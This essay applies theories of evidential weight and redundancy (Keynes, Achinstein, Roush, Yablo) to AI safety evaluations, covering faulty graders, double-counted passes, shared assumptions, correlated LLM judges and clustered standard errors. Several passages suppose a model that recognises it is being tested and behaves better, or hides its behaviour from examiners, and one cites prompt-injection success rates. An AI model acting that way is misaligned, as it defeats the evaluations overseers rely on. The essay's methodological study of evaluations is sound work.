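Both measures are based on how narrowly the evidence confines a quantity, but more evidence doesn't always narrow the range. Keynes makes this point about the "probable error", the distance from the most probable value within which the true value has an even chance of falling.

Keynes's example is a quantity that could be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, with 5 the most likely. New evidence then rules out 6 and 7, so the remaining values are further apart. If the five values had probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, for instance, ruling out 6 and 7 would raise the standard deviation from about 1.2 to 1.5. Keynes says that the weight has still increased, although it would have fallen if weight were measured by how narrow the distribution is.

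### Can new evidence reduce weight?

Keynes holds that every addition of relevant evidence increases weight. Peden points out that Keynes assumes this without arguing for it, and several philosophers have rejected it. Jochen Runde argues that new evidence can reveal that the existing evidence is more limited than people thought. This fits Keynes's description of weight as a comparison between relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance, since a discovery can make people aware of much that they don't know.

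In Brian Weatherson's poker example, a player who hasn't yet looked at his opponent can calculate that her chance of holding a straight flush is 40 in 2,598,960, or about 1 in 65,000. He then considers her expression, her tone of voice and what he remembers of her bluffing. All of this is relevant, but he can no longer give a precise probability. Weatherson thinks it natural to say that the player's evidence now has less weight.

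In Peden's numerical version, an urn holds 100 lottery tickets, ten of them blue, so the probability of drawing a blue one is 0.1. Someone then learns that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where the proportion of blue tickets is somewhere between 0.2 and 1. The 0.1 no longer applies, because the top of the urn is unlike the rest. The probability becomes the interval 0.2–1, and the weight on Kyburg's measure falls from 1 to 0.2.

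Conflicting tests can have the same effect. In an example from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, people want to know whether the volume of a hollow cube lies in a certain range. They can measure the liquid that fills the cube, or a rod cut to the length of an edge. The probability that the volume is in the range is between 1% and 3% given the liquid measurement, and between 97% and 99% given the rod measurement. If they knew how often the two methods give each combination of results, they could work out a combined probability. If they don't know this, Kyburg's theory gives an interval that covers both results, from 1% to 99%, and the weight falls from 0.98 to 0.02. Examiners would be in the same position if two evaluations of a model disagreed and nobody knew how the evaluations' errors were related.

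Peden defends these verdicts by distinguishing two meanings of "quantity of evidence". One is the number of relevant statements a person has, which goes up in all these cases. The other is how much information those statements together provide about the hypothesis, which can go down. He thinks Keynes meant the second.

That is hard to reconcile with Keynes's example of the values from 5 to 9, where new evidence widens the spread but he still insists that the weight has grown. It seems better to use "weight" for the amount of relevant evidence, as Keynes does, and to say that in the lottery case the evidence has gained weight but become less precise. The disagreement is then largely about the word, since both sides can accept that a person may learn something relevant and end up with a vaguer opinion.

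### A faulty grader

The hardest case for Keynes is when people learn that their evidence was bad. Peden imagines a researcher studying a homeopathic medicine who learns that its trials were fraudulent, because nobody ever carried them out. The news is relevant, so on Keynes's view it adds weight, even though the researcher now has none of the trial data he thought he had.

Something similar could happen with a safety evaluation. Examiners often use a grader, a program that marks each of the model's answers as harmful or harmless. Suppose the grader marks 20 answers out of 1,000 as harmful. The estimated harm rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. Auditors then find that the grader never marks a harmless answer as harmful, but misses an unknown share of the harmful ones, between none and nine in ten. The 1,000 answers could therefore include between 20 and 200 harmful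 ones. Allowing for chance as well, the harm rate could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 22.6%. On Kyburg's measure, the weight falls from 0.98 to 0.79.

The examiners know more after the audit, but their picture of the model is vaguer. On Keynes's view the weight has gone up, because the audit is relevant and they still have the grader's marks. But before the audit they would have overestimated the weight, since the narrow range depended on the grader working, and they may have had no evidence that it did. The audit lowered their *estimate* of how much evidence they had, which is close to Runde's point.

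The examiners are still better off than the researcher with the fraudulent trials, because the model's 1,000 answers exist and people can read them. If the examiners regrade the answers by hand and find that 60 are harmful, the range narrows to about 4.6% to 7.7% without any new prompts.

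## Does a result that follows from or repeats an earlier one add anything?

A model that gives no harmful answers to 500 prompts must have given none to the first 120 of them. For examiners who know the result for all 500, the result for the first 120 is therefore an entailed result. It doesn't change the balance of their evidence, and the proof takes two lines. Let $E_1$ be the result for the 500 prompts and $E_2$ the result for the first 120. Since $E_1$ entails $E_2$, the statement "$E_1$ and $E_2$" is true in exactly the same cases as $E_1$ alone, so

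$$P(H\mid E_1\wedge E_2)=\frac{P(H\wedge E_1\wedge E_2)}{P(E_1\wedge E_2)}=\frac{P(H\wedge E_1)}{P(E_1)}=P(H\mid E_1)$$

This entailment theorem holds for every hypothesis and every prior, as long as $E_1$ had some chance of being true.

If $E_1$ entails $E_2$, learning $E_2$ after $E_1$ doesn't add weight either. $E_2$ is irrelevant on Keynes's strict definition, because the examiners could already infer from $E_1$ anything they can infer from both results together. Carnap's objection to that definition applies only to facts that were not already certain, and $E_2$ became certain once the examiners learned $E_1$.

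The order in which they hear the results affects how much evidence each one seems to add, but not the total. If they hear about the 120 prompts first, that result does add evidence, and the result for all 500 then adds the rest.

### Counting a clean sheet twice

Suppose the examiners want to know whether a model's harm rate is 0.1% or 1%, and they treat the prompts as independent given the rate. A harmless answer has a probability of 0.999 at the lower rate and 0.99 at the higher one. The likelihood ratio for 500 harmless answers in a row is therefore

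$$\left(\frac{0.999}{0.99}\right)^{500}\approx 92$$

The same calculation for 120 harmless answers gives about 3. If a developer lists the two results separately, a reader may multiply 92 by 3 and get about 273 to 1 (calculated from unrounded figures).

| Harmless answers counted | Likelihood ratio for the lower rate | Probability of the lower rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The first 120 | 3.0 | 74.8% |
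| The other 380 | 31 | 96.9% |
| All 500 | 92 | 98.9% |
| All 500, then the first 120 again | 273 (wrong) | 99.6% (wrong) |

Multiplying the ratios for the first 120 answers and the other 380 is correct, because no answer is in both groups. Multiplying the ratios for all 500 and the first 120 counts 120 answers twice, as if the examiners had sent 620 prompts. This mistake cuts the probability of the higher rate from about 1.1% to 0.4%, but it looks small in the probability of the lower rate, which is close to 100% either way.

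Bayes's rule doesn't allow this multiplication, because once the examiners know $E_1$, the likelihood ratio for $E_2$ must be calculated given $E_1$. A model with no harmful answers in 500 is certain to have none in the first 120, whichever rate is true, so the ratio is 1/1 = 1.

### Scores under a total

A model with a perfect score on the whole list must also have a perfect score on every part of it, but a high average leaves the scores on the parts uncertain. Suppose a model answers 490 of the 500 prompts harmlessly, a score of 98%. The first 120 prompts could account for all ten harmful answers or none of them, so the score on those 120 could be anywhere from 91.7% to 100%. Examiners who learn that score therefore learn something new.

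The new information may not bear on the hypothesis, though. Where the ten harmful answers fell doesn't affect the estimated harm rate if every prompt has the same chance of a harmful answer, but it matters a great deal if the 120 prompts all concern one kind of harm and the hypothesis is about that harm.

The total can also guarantee a *pass* on the 120 prompts without determining the exact score on them. If the pass mark is 90%, a model with ten harmful answers in the whole list must pass, because it would score 91.7% even if all ten were among the 120. A developer who reports the 98% adds nothing by also reporting the pass, though few readers would notice.

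A total can also follow from its parts. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports how often Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to requests that broke the company's rules: 98.45% with standard thinking, 99.06% with extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers), and 98.76% overall. The overall figure is the average of the other two, so it adds no evidence for a reader who has those two and knows that the modes count equally.

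Readers can't work out the two parts from the total alone, and sometimes the parts matter more than the total. On single requests, Claude Opus 5.5 responded harmlessly slightly less often than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic adds that the drop came mainly from requests about illegal substances, which the overall rates alone don't show.

### Strict and lenient thresholds

A model that meets a strict standard must also meet a more lenient one of the same kind. For instance, a model that resists 200 attempts at an attack must have resisted the first. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a blog post on Claude Opus 4.6, reports that prompt injection attacks on the model while it worked with code succeeded 0% of the time, both with one attempt and with 200. If the single attempt was one of the 200, the one-attempt result adds nothing to the 200-attempt result.

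A good result on the lenient test, which allows one attempt, doesn't entail a good result on the strict test, which allows 200. Against the earlier Opus 4.5, without extended thinking, the attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time with one attempt but 17.5% of the time with 200. Someone who had seen only the first figure would have learned much from the second.

OpenAI's capability thresholds are also ordered, with Critical above High. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't. It follows that Sol doesn't reach Critical either, so stating that separately would add nothing. Knowing that Astra reaches High doesn't tell us whether it also reaches Critical.

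This entailment holds between verdicts but not between test scores. In biology, OpenAI uses different sets of evaluations for the High and Critical thresholds, so a model could in principle do badly on the first set and well on the second. That would be surprising, and it would be a good reason to suspect that the High evaluations had missed something. The Critical evaluations can therefore add evidence even about a model that OpenAI has already judged to be below High.

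### Scoring the same answers again

Examiners sometimes use a second grader to rescore answers. The new scores don't follow from the old ones, because graders make mistakes and differ over borderline answers. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, had two language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, sort the same 35,005 answers into refusals, partial help and full compliance. The two models agreed on 89.1% of the answers.

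Most of their disagreements were over answers that only Llama counted as refusals. Claude counted 28,136 answers as refusals, and Llama counted all but 203 of those as refusals too. Llama counted 30,453 answers as refusals, but Claude did not count 2,520 of those, including 940 that it classed as full compliance. Claude's standard for a refusal was stricter, so a refusal on its scoring nearly implied a refusal on Llama's. Someone who already had Claude's refusals would therefore have learned very little from Llama's, but someone who had Llama's first would have learned more from Claude's.

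Even the same grader doesn't always repeat itself. When Larsen compared pairs of identical answers from one of the tested models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Claude gave the two copies different labels 3.6% of the time. (It ran at a setting that makes its output partly random.)

The answers themselves limit what a second scoring can add. Suppose a grader misses half of all harmful answers, never marks a harmless one as harmful, and finds no harmful answers among the 500. The likelihood ratio in favour of the 0.1% rate is then only about 9.5, because the grader would miss half of the harmful answers at either rate. Now suppose a second grader has the same error rates, misses answers independently of the first, and also finds none. Together they would catch three quarters of the harmful answers, so the ratio rises to about 30.

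Multiplying 9.5 by 9.5 would give 91, which is three times too high, because it treats the second scoring as if it came from 500 new answers. A person who read every answer perfectly would bring the ratio to 92. After that, the examiners could raise it only by getting more answers from the model, not by scoring the same ones again.

### Running the same prompts again

When examiners send a model the same prompts again, how much the new answers add depends on how much the model's answers vary. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, running each request 20 times. The runs used four temperatures (settings that control how random the model's word choice is), with five seeds (numbers that start the random process) at each temperature.

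Even at temperature 0, where a model should in theory give the same answer every time, between 5% and 12% of requests, depending on the model, got a different label in at least one of the five runs. Small differences in how the hardware does the calculations probably explain some of these changes, and inconsistent grading explains others. At temperature 1, the range was 13% to 24%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label from the five runs on 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. A rerun therefore adds more when the temperature is high.

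Repeating a request also adds more for some subjects than for others. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers got the most common label. With Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. After one refusal on self-harm, another run of the same request would usually have produced another refusal. A single refusal to reproduce a copyrighted text was much weaker evidence of what the model would do next time. All four models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and larger ones may be steadier.

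Reruns are easy to overcount. If a model gives no harmful answers in five runs of the same 500 prompts, someone who treats the 2,500 answers as independent will raise the single-run likelihood ratio of 92 to the fifth power and get almost 7 billion. If the model gives the same answers in every run, the correct ratio is still 92. For a real model, the ratio is between the two and probably much closer to 92, since most of Larsen's requests got the same label every time.

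The attacks on Opus 4.5 support the same conclusion. If each attempt had had an independent 0.7% chance of success, about 75% of the attacks would have succeeded within 200 attempts, but only 17.5% did. The most likely explanation is that a few targets were weak and most were not, so after one failed attempt on a target, further failures were more likely.

Different benchmarks can partly repeat each other when they contain duplicate requests. Larsen took requests from two public lists, AdvBench and HarmBench, and had to remove those that were identical or almost identical. A developer who reports a pass on each list without removing the duplicates will count some requests twice.

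### Two newspapers and a lottery

A redundant result leaves a claim's probability unchanged once the earlier results are known, even though, unlike an entailed result, it doesn't follow from them. The philosopher Peter Achinstein argues that such a result can still be evidence. He rejects the "positive relevance" view, on which something is evidence for a claim only if it raises the claim's probability.

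In Achinstein's example, a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. The *New York Times* reports that Bill Clinton owns all but one of the tickets, and then the *Washington Post* reports the same. Achinstein thinks the probability that Clinton wins is 999/1000 after the first report and doesn't change after the second. Yet the *Post*'s report seems to be strong evidence that Clinton will win, so he concludes that evidence for a claim need not raise the claim's probability.

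In *Positive Relevance Defended*, the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush (2004) replies that Achinstein has the first number wrong. The probability can be 999/1000 after one report only if that report makes it certain that Clinton owns the tickets, and it can't, because newspapers make mistakes and print corrections. Suppose the *Times* report makes it 95% likely that he owns them, and that he has no tickets if the report is false. His chance of winning is then about 94.9%. If the *Post* checked the story for itself, and is 20 times as likely to print it if it is true as if it is false, his chance rises to about 99.6%. If the *Post* always copies the *Times*, his chance stays at 94.9%, but then it no longer seems odd to say that the second report adds nothing.

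It may still seem strange that whichever report a person reads second appears to be the weaker evidence. Roush thinks this is a problem only for people who measure the strength of evidence by the rise in probability. If the reports are independent, the *Post*'s report multiplies the odds that Clinton owns the tickets by 20 whether the person reads it first or second.

Achinstein's other example is harder to dismiss because nobody disputes its numbers. David takes a medicine that relieves his symptoms within two hours in 95% of cases. Fifteen minutes later he takes another, which works in 90% of cases but completely blocks the first. His chance of relief falls from 95% to 90%. Achinstein says that taking the second medicine is still evidence that David will get better, because it is 90% effective and any relief he gets will come from it.

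Roush replies that the claim is ambiguous. Taking both medicines is certainly evidence that David will recover compared with taking neither, and it raises the probability that he will. But a friend who already knew about the first medicine would be annoyed if someone promised her new evidence that David would recover and then told her about the second. She would have learned how he is likely to recover, and that his chances are slightly worse.

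In a reply in the same journal, *A Challenge to Positive Relevance Theorists* (online 2022), Achinstein maintains that Roush's criticisms of both examples fail. The two disagree about a probability in the lottery case, and Roush is clearly right about it as long as the newspapers can make mistakes. Achinstein could repair the example by stipulating that the *Times* is infallible, which would make the *Post*'s report redundant. But then the lottery case would raise the same question as the medicine case, where both accept every probability and disagree only about whether to call something evidence.

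Whether such a result adds anything depends largely on what we already take as given. The *Post*'s report greatly raises the probability that Clinton wins if we know only the rules of the lottery, but doesn't raise it at all if we also have an infallible report in the *Times*. A commenter on *Evidence and counterexample to positive relevance*, a forum post about the example, makes a similar point by imagining someone who watched Clinton buy the tickets and is then told about it.

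Holding more fixed doesn't fully resolve the question, because Achinstein's own account of evidence also requires an explanatory connection, and the second medicine has one. The word "evidence" may have several legitimate uses. Fennell and Cartwright (2009), in *Does Roush show that evidence should be probable?*, find three in Roush's later work: relevance, leveraging and grounds for knowledge.

It makes sense to judge each pass in a battery of evaluations by what it adds to the results readers already have. A developer who reports seven passes can truthfully call each one evidence of safety if each would, on its own, raise the probability that the system is safe. But the seventh may not raise that probability once readers know about the other six.

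### Are there exceptions to the theorem?

Examiners may have misrecorded the first result. Suppose a record shows no harmful answers to the 500 prompts, but the examiners think there is a 10% chance that whoever compiled it overlooked exactly one, equally likely to be any of the 500. They carefully reread the first 120 answers and find nothing harmful. An overlooked answer would have had a 76% chance of being among the other 380, so the probability that the record is correct rises from 90% to about 92%.

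The theorem doesn't apply here because its premise is false. A clean sheet entails that the first 120 answers were harmless, but a *record* of a clean sheet doesn't, just as a newspaper report doesn't entail what it reports. The rereading adds a little balance and a little weight.

People can also overlook an entailment. An examiner who hears that a model scored 98% on 500 prompts may become more confident on hearing that it also scored above 90% on the first 120, because she hasn't worked out that it had to. The first result does entail the second this time, but the assumption that her degrees of belief obey the rules of probability is false. Those rules require her to be certain of anything her evidence entails. Keynes's strict definition concerns what people *can* infer, not what they have inferred, so the score on the 120 prompts adds no weight either. It follows from the first score,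 so her confidence should have been just as high before she heard it.

In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) argues that two statements can be true in exactly the same circumstances and still be different evidence, because people also form views about which facts make a statement true.

Suppose Al and Betty each toss a coin behind a curtain, and someone holds up a sign saying that at least one landed heads. Three equally likely outcomes remain, so the probability that both landed heads is 1/3. Now suppose the curtain is still open on the left, and a spectator sees the left-hand coin land heads without knowing whose it is. She also learns that at least one coin landed heads, but for her the probability that both did is 1/2.

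Yablo proposes a rule that takes account of what a person may have been observing. If $O$ is the event through which she learns something, and $t_1, t_2, \dots$ are the facts it may have revealed to her, then her new probability for $H$ should be

$$P_{\text{new}}(H)=\sum_i P_{\text{new}}(O\text{ reveals }t_i)\times P_{\text{old}}(H\mid O\text{ reveals }t_i)$$

Yablo applies the rule to a patient whose doctor says that her ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken", which is logically equivalent to saying that it is sprained. If sprains and breaks are independent and a break was 50% likely beforehand, conditioning on the doctor's statement leaves the probability of a break at 50%. But the patient may think the examination was equally likely to have revealed only a sprain or both a sprain and a break. A break is still 50% likely in the first case and certain in the second, so the rule gives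 it a probability of ½ × ½ + ½ × 1, or 75%.

This example doesn't refute the theorem, though it looks like a counterexample. "The ankle is sprained" entails "the ankle is sprained, or sprained and broken", yet a patient who already knew about the sprain would presumably still be alarmed to hear the longer statement. The theorem needs only that equivalent statements always give a hypothesis the same conditional probability, which Yablo accepts. He rejects the further assumption that people who learn a statement should always adopt their old probabilities conditional on it.

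The usual reply is that the spectator and the patient learned more than Yablo's statements express. The spectator also knows that the *left-hand* coin landed heads, and conditioning on that gives 1/2. The patient also knows which words the doctor chose. If doctors are three times as likely to use those words when the ankle is broken as when it isn't, ordinary conditioning gives 75% as well. On this account the theorem's premise fails, because a sprain doesn't entail that a doctor will mention a break.

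Yablo concedes that nothing is definitively wrong with this reply, but he thinks that a full description of what someone saw or heard would often be bafflingly complex, and that nobody could say in advance what probabilities it supports. That may be true of a glimpse of a coin, but it is less of a worry for test results, because examiners write them down and can usually say what else a reader has learned.

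Suppose a system card reports no harmful answers to 500 prompts, and then adds that there were none to the 120 prompts about weapons. Readers learn from the addition that 120 of the prompts were about weapons, which doesn't follow from the total. That is relevant to anyone who had worried that the list left weapons out. But the 120 harmless answers are already among the 500, so readers still can't multiply the odds by another 3.

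## How much does another pass add when the tests share an assumption?

Even when two tests use different prompts and neither result implies the other, both can go wrong for the same reason. For example, if one grader marks every answer in a battery of tests and can't recognise a certain kind of harmful answer, it will miss that kind in every test. The model may also recognise when it is being tested and behave better than it does in use. A shared assumption is a condition that several evaluations all depend on, and its failure makes them all unreliable.

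### Six passes again

In the earlier battery of six tests, a safe model always passed, and an unsafe one passed each test half the time, independently. Now suppose that in a fraction $a$ of the cases where the model is unsafe, a shared assumption fails and the model passes everything. In the other unsafe cases it still passes each test half the time, independently. An unsafe model then passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $a+(1-a)\,0.5^n$. A safe model does so with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is

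$$\frac{1}{a+(1-a)\,0.5^n}$$

As $n$ grows, $0.5^n$ shrinks towards zero and the likelihood ratio approaches $1/a$. More passes of this kind cannot raise it above this ceiling. The table uses $a=0.2$ and a prior probability of 50%.

| Passes | Odds that the model is safe | Probability | Probability if the tests were independent | Probability that the assumption has failed, if the model is unsafe |
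|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 62.5% | 66.7% | 33% |
| 2 | 2.5 to 1 | 71.4% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 3.3 to 1 | 76.9% | 88.9% | 67% |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 94.1% | 80% |
| 5 | 4.4 to 1 | 81.6% | 97.0% | 89% |
| 6 | 4.7 to 1 | 82.5% | 98.5% | 94% |
| Endless | 5 to 1 | 83.3% | 100% | 100% |

The sixth pass multiplies the odds that the model is safe by only 1.06, whereas an independent pass would double them. This is because an unsafe model that has already passed five tests has a 94% chance of passing the sixth, compared with 50% if the tests were independent.

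The shared assumption also makes each test slightly weaker on its own, because an unsafe model now passes it 60% of the time. This explains only a small part of the gap, since six *independent* tests with that pass rate would still give odds of 21 to 1, or a probability of 95.5%.

Stricter tests don't raise the ceiling either. If an unsafe model could never pass a test while the assumption held, a single pass would give odds of exactly 5 to 1, and a second pass would add nothing.

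A pass on a test that doesn't depend on the assumption adds much more. Suppose an unsafe model passes such a test half the time, whether or not the assumption has failed. One pass then doubles the odds that the model is safe from 4.7:1 to 9.4:1, which is a probability of 90.4%. More passes on the original kind of test could never raise the probability above 83.3%.

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques, each with a 0.1 probability of failing. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 0.1 if they always fail together.

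### A number nobody has measured

The final probability depends heavily on $a$, as the next table shows for a 50% prior.

| Share of unsafe cases in which the assumption fails | Probability of safety after six passes | Ceiling | Probability after endless passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | none | 100% |
| 1% | 97.5% | 100 | 99.0% |
| 5% | 93.9% | 20 | 95.2% |
| 10% | 89.8% | 10 | 90.9% |
| 20% | 82.5% | 5 | 83.3% |
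| 50% | 66.3% | 2 | 66.7% |

To get from even odds to a 99% probability of safety, examiners need a likelihood ratio of 99. They can reach it only if the assumption fails in no more than about 1% of unsafe cases. Someone who started at a 10% probability would need an even higher ratio, and with $a=0.2$, endless passes would bring them only to 36%.

Nobody has measured $a$ for a real battery. Examiners would need a collection of unsafe models like the ones a developer might actually produce, and would have to count how many pass every test. Kaur recommends something easier, which is to run the test on a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. This shows how often the test detects the capability when it is present. But if the model under examination behaves differently when it infers that it is being tested, and the reference model doesn't, the control makes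 the test look better than it is. In the example, examiners could learn the 50% pass rate from such a control and still not know $a$.

The ceiling remains even if the examiners are unsure about $a$. The probability that an unsafe model passes every test is linear in $a$, so only the examiners' expected value of $a$ matters. Suppose they are 90% sure that the assumption can't fail, but think that if it can, it fails in half of all unsafe cases. Their expected value of $a$ is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which gives a ceiling of 1/0.05 = 20.

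### What the later passes add

The last column of the first table shows that after six passes, nearly all the remaining probability that the model is unsafe belongs to cases where the assumption has failed. If the assumption held, an unsafe model would probably have failed a test by then. Further tests of the same kind can't separate the remaining unsafe cases from safe ones, because the model passes either way. The refusals in the nerve agent example had the same defect, since they couldn't distinguish a model that didn't know the recipe from one that reliably withheld it.

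Further tests of the same kind are therefore unlikely to change the verdict of 82.5% much. A seventh pass would raise it to 82.9%. A failure would reduce it to zero, but the model has only about a 0.5% chance of failing the seventh test and about a 1% chance of ever failing a test of this kind. It has an almost 9% chance of failing a test that doesn't share the assumption.

Checking the assumption itself could move the verdict further still. Suppose the tests all assume that the grader works, and the grader is as likely to be broken when the model is safe as when it isn't. A broken grader passes everything, so if an audit found that it was broken, the six passes would be worthless and the probability that the model is safe would go back to 50%. If the audit found that the grader worked, the probability would rise to 98.5%. After six passes, there is about a one in three chance that the grader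 is broken, and weighting the two results by that chance gives the figure of 82.5%.

On Keynes's view, each of six such passes adds weight to the evidence, because each changes the probability a little and is therefore relevant. But his rule for comparing weights doesn't rank seven passes of one kind against six of that kind plus one of another. His comparison of relevant knowledge with relevant ignorance is more helpful here. By the sixth pass, the examiners know a great deal about how the model does on tests of this kind, but they still know nothing about whether the shared assumption holds, and almost all their remaining doubt about the model's safety depends on that.

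Six passes are fairly weighty evidence that the model will pass a seventh test, but much less weighty evidence that it is safe. A stable verdict therefore doesn't show that the evidence about safety is weighty, and anyone who calls the evidence weighty should say which question it bears on.

### Perfect records and partial failures

The example assumes that safe models never fail a test. If they sometimes do, a long perfect record can count against a model. Suppose a safe model passes each test 95% of the time, and everything else stays the same. The likelihood ratio in favour of safety peaks at about 3.5 after six passes, then falls to 1.8 after 20 and just under 1 after 32. By then a safe model would probably have failed at least once, while the kind of unsafe model that always passes would not have.

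*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows how further positive results can weaken a conclusion, using the example of a Roman pot that is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element themselves, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The probability that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive results in a row. It falls to about 62% after 20 and approaches 50% as positive results continue.

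Gunn and colleagues also apply their analysis to police line-ups, using error rates from experiments with witnesses. If there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. They think this vindicates a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if every judge voted to condemn him.

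The probability that a model is safe can return to the prior or fall below it, depending on whether the failure favours unsafe models. A broken grader passes safe and unsafe models alike, just as added clay is equally common in British and Italian pots, so in both cases a perfect record eventually becomes uninformative. But if only unsafe models have a reason to hide their behaviour from examiners, a perfect record can lower the probability of safety below the prior.

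The ceiling also depends on unsafe models always passing when the assumption fails. Suppose again that safe models always pass, but that an unsafe model passes each test only 95% of the time in that case. It will eventually fail a test, so there is no ceiling, but the odds rise slowly. It takes 50 passes to reach odds of about 65 to 1, which six independent tests almost achieve.

### The effective number of tests

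Statisticians often deal with related tests by working out how many independent ones they are worth. Suppose $n$ measurements have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ (a measure of spread), and the errors of any two have correlation $r$, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)r\big]$$

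The average of $m$ independent measurements has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Twenty tests with a correlation of 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent tests. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, which here is 2. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to find how many judgments are needed for a given effective number. With a correlation of 0.5, 19 judgments are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, 199 are equivalent to 1.99, and it would take infinitely many to reach 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already found that such limits tend to be very low.

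*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies the formula to language models that judge other models' answers. The errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three judges that were more accurate and came from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth only 1.4.

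In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how two sentences were related, such as whether one followed from or contradicted the other. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The nine models provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges, and at the same correlation, a panel of any size could provide no more than about 2.6 judges' worth. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, or odds of 10 to 1. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. These were language tasks, not safety evaluations, but the results are a reason for caution about test batteries that rely on language models as graders.

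The effective number and the likelihood ratio in the six-pass example both have limits, but they are different quantities, and an effective number doesn't determine the likelihood ratio of a run of passes. The formula for the effective number describes the precision of an *average*. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that even for an average, the formula applies directly to the raw errors only if they all have the same variance. Hossain and colleagues add that their figure of 3.5 doesn't predict how often a majority of the judges will be right.

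In the example with $a=0.2$, the correlation between passing one test and passing another is 1/6 among unsafe models, so the effective number of tests can never exceed six. A single pass has a likelihood ratio of 5/3. Treating an unlimited series of passes as six independent ones would give a likelihood ratio of $(5/3)^6$, or about 21, but the true ceiling is 5.

In a different hypothetical population of unsafe models, none is certain to pass every test, but some pass more easily than others. Their pass rates follow a Beta(3,2) distribution, which has a mean of 60%. The average pass rate and the correlation are the same as before, so the effective numbers are too.

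| Passes | Effective number of tests | Likelihood ratio if a fifth of unsafe models pass everything | Likelihood ratio if pass rates follow Beta(3,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 46 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 893 |

The second population has no ceiling because every model in it will eventually fail a test. Correlation measures how much tests tend to err together, but not whether some unsafe models will pass *all* of them.

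Jury theory contains a similar contrast. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if jurors' votes are independent given whether the defendant is guilty, and each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, a large enough jury is almost certain to reach the right verdict. Earlier work on jurors who influence one another mostly found that the jury still approaches certainty, but more slowly. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that real juries face a lower limit because all the jurors see the same evidence. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime, it may mislead all of them. Adding jurors corrects individual errors in reading the evidence, but the chance of a correct verdict can at best approach the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

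The correlation between tests can also be high when they share no assumption. In the original battery of six independent tests, suppose half the models are safe and half are unsafe. Across all the models, the correlation between passing one test and passing another is 1/3, because safe models pass both. The formula would count the six tests as only 2.25 independent tests, although six passes still give odds of 64 to 1. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this mistake in a similar problem by calculating the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers. For safety tests, evaluators would have to calculate it separately for safe and unsafe models, which requires knowing which models are safe.

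### Related prompts and clustered standard errors

Prompts within a single test are often related too, since test designers commonly write many versions of one request. This affects the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the examiners drew a fresh set of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a version that allows for clusters, or groups of related questions. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$, and $\bar{s}$ is the average over all $n$ questions, then in a slightly simplified form

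$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i\,(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds the differences between each score in a cluster and the average. If the differences all have the same sign, the sum is large, and squaring it makes it count for much more. Unrelated differences partly cancel out.

Suppose a test has 500 prompts, ten wordings of each of 50 requests, and the model gives ten harmful answers. The harm rate is 2%, and the ordinary standard error is about 0.6 percentage points. If the ten harmful answers came from ten different requests, the clustered standard error is also about 0.6 points. If all ten came from the same request, it is 2.0 points, because the examiners have found only one weak spot among 50 requests. A new set of 50 requests might easily contain no weak spots, or three.

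Using results from Anthropic models, Miller found that clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so a factor of 3.05 means DROP's 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 unrelated ones.

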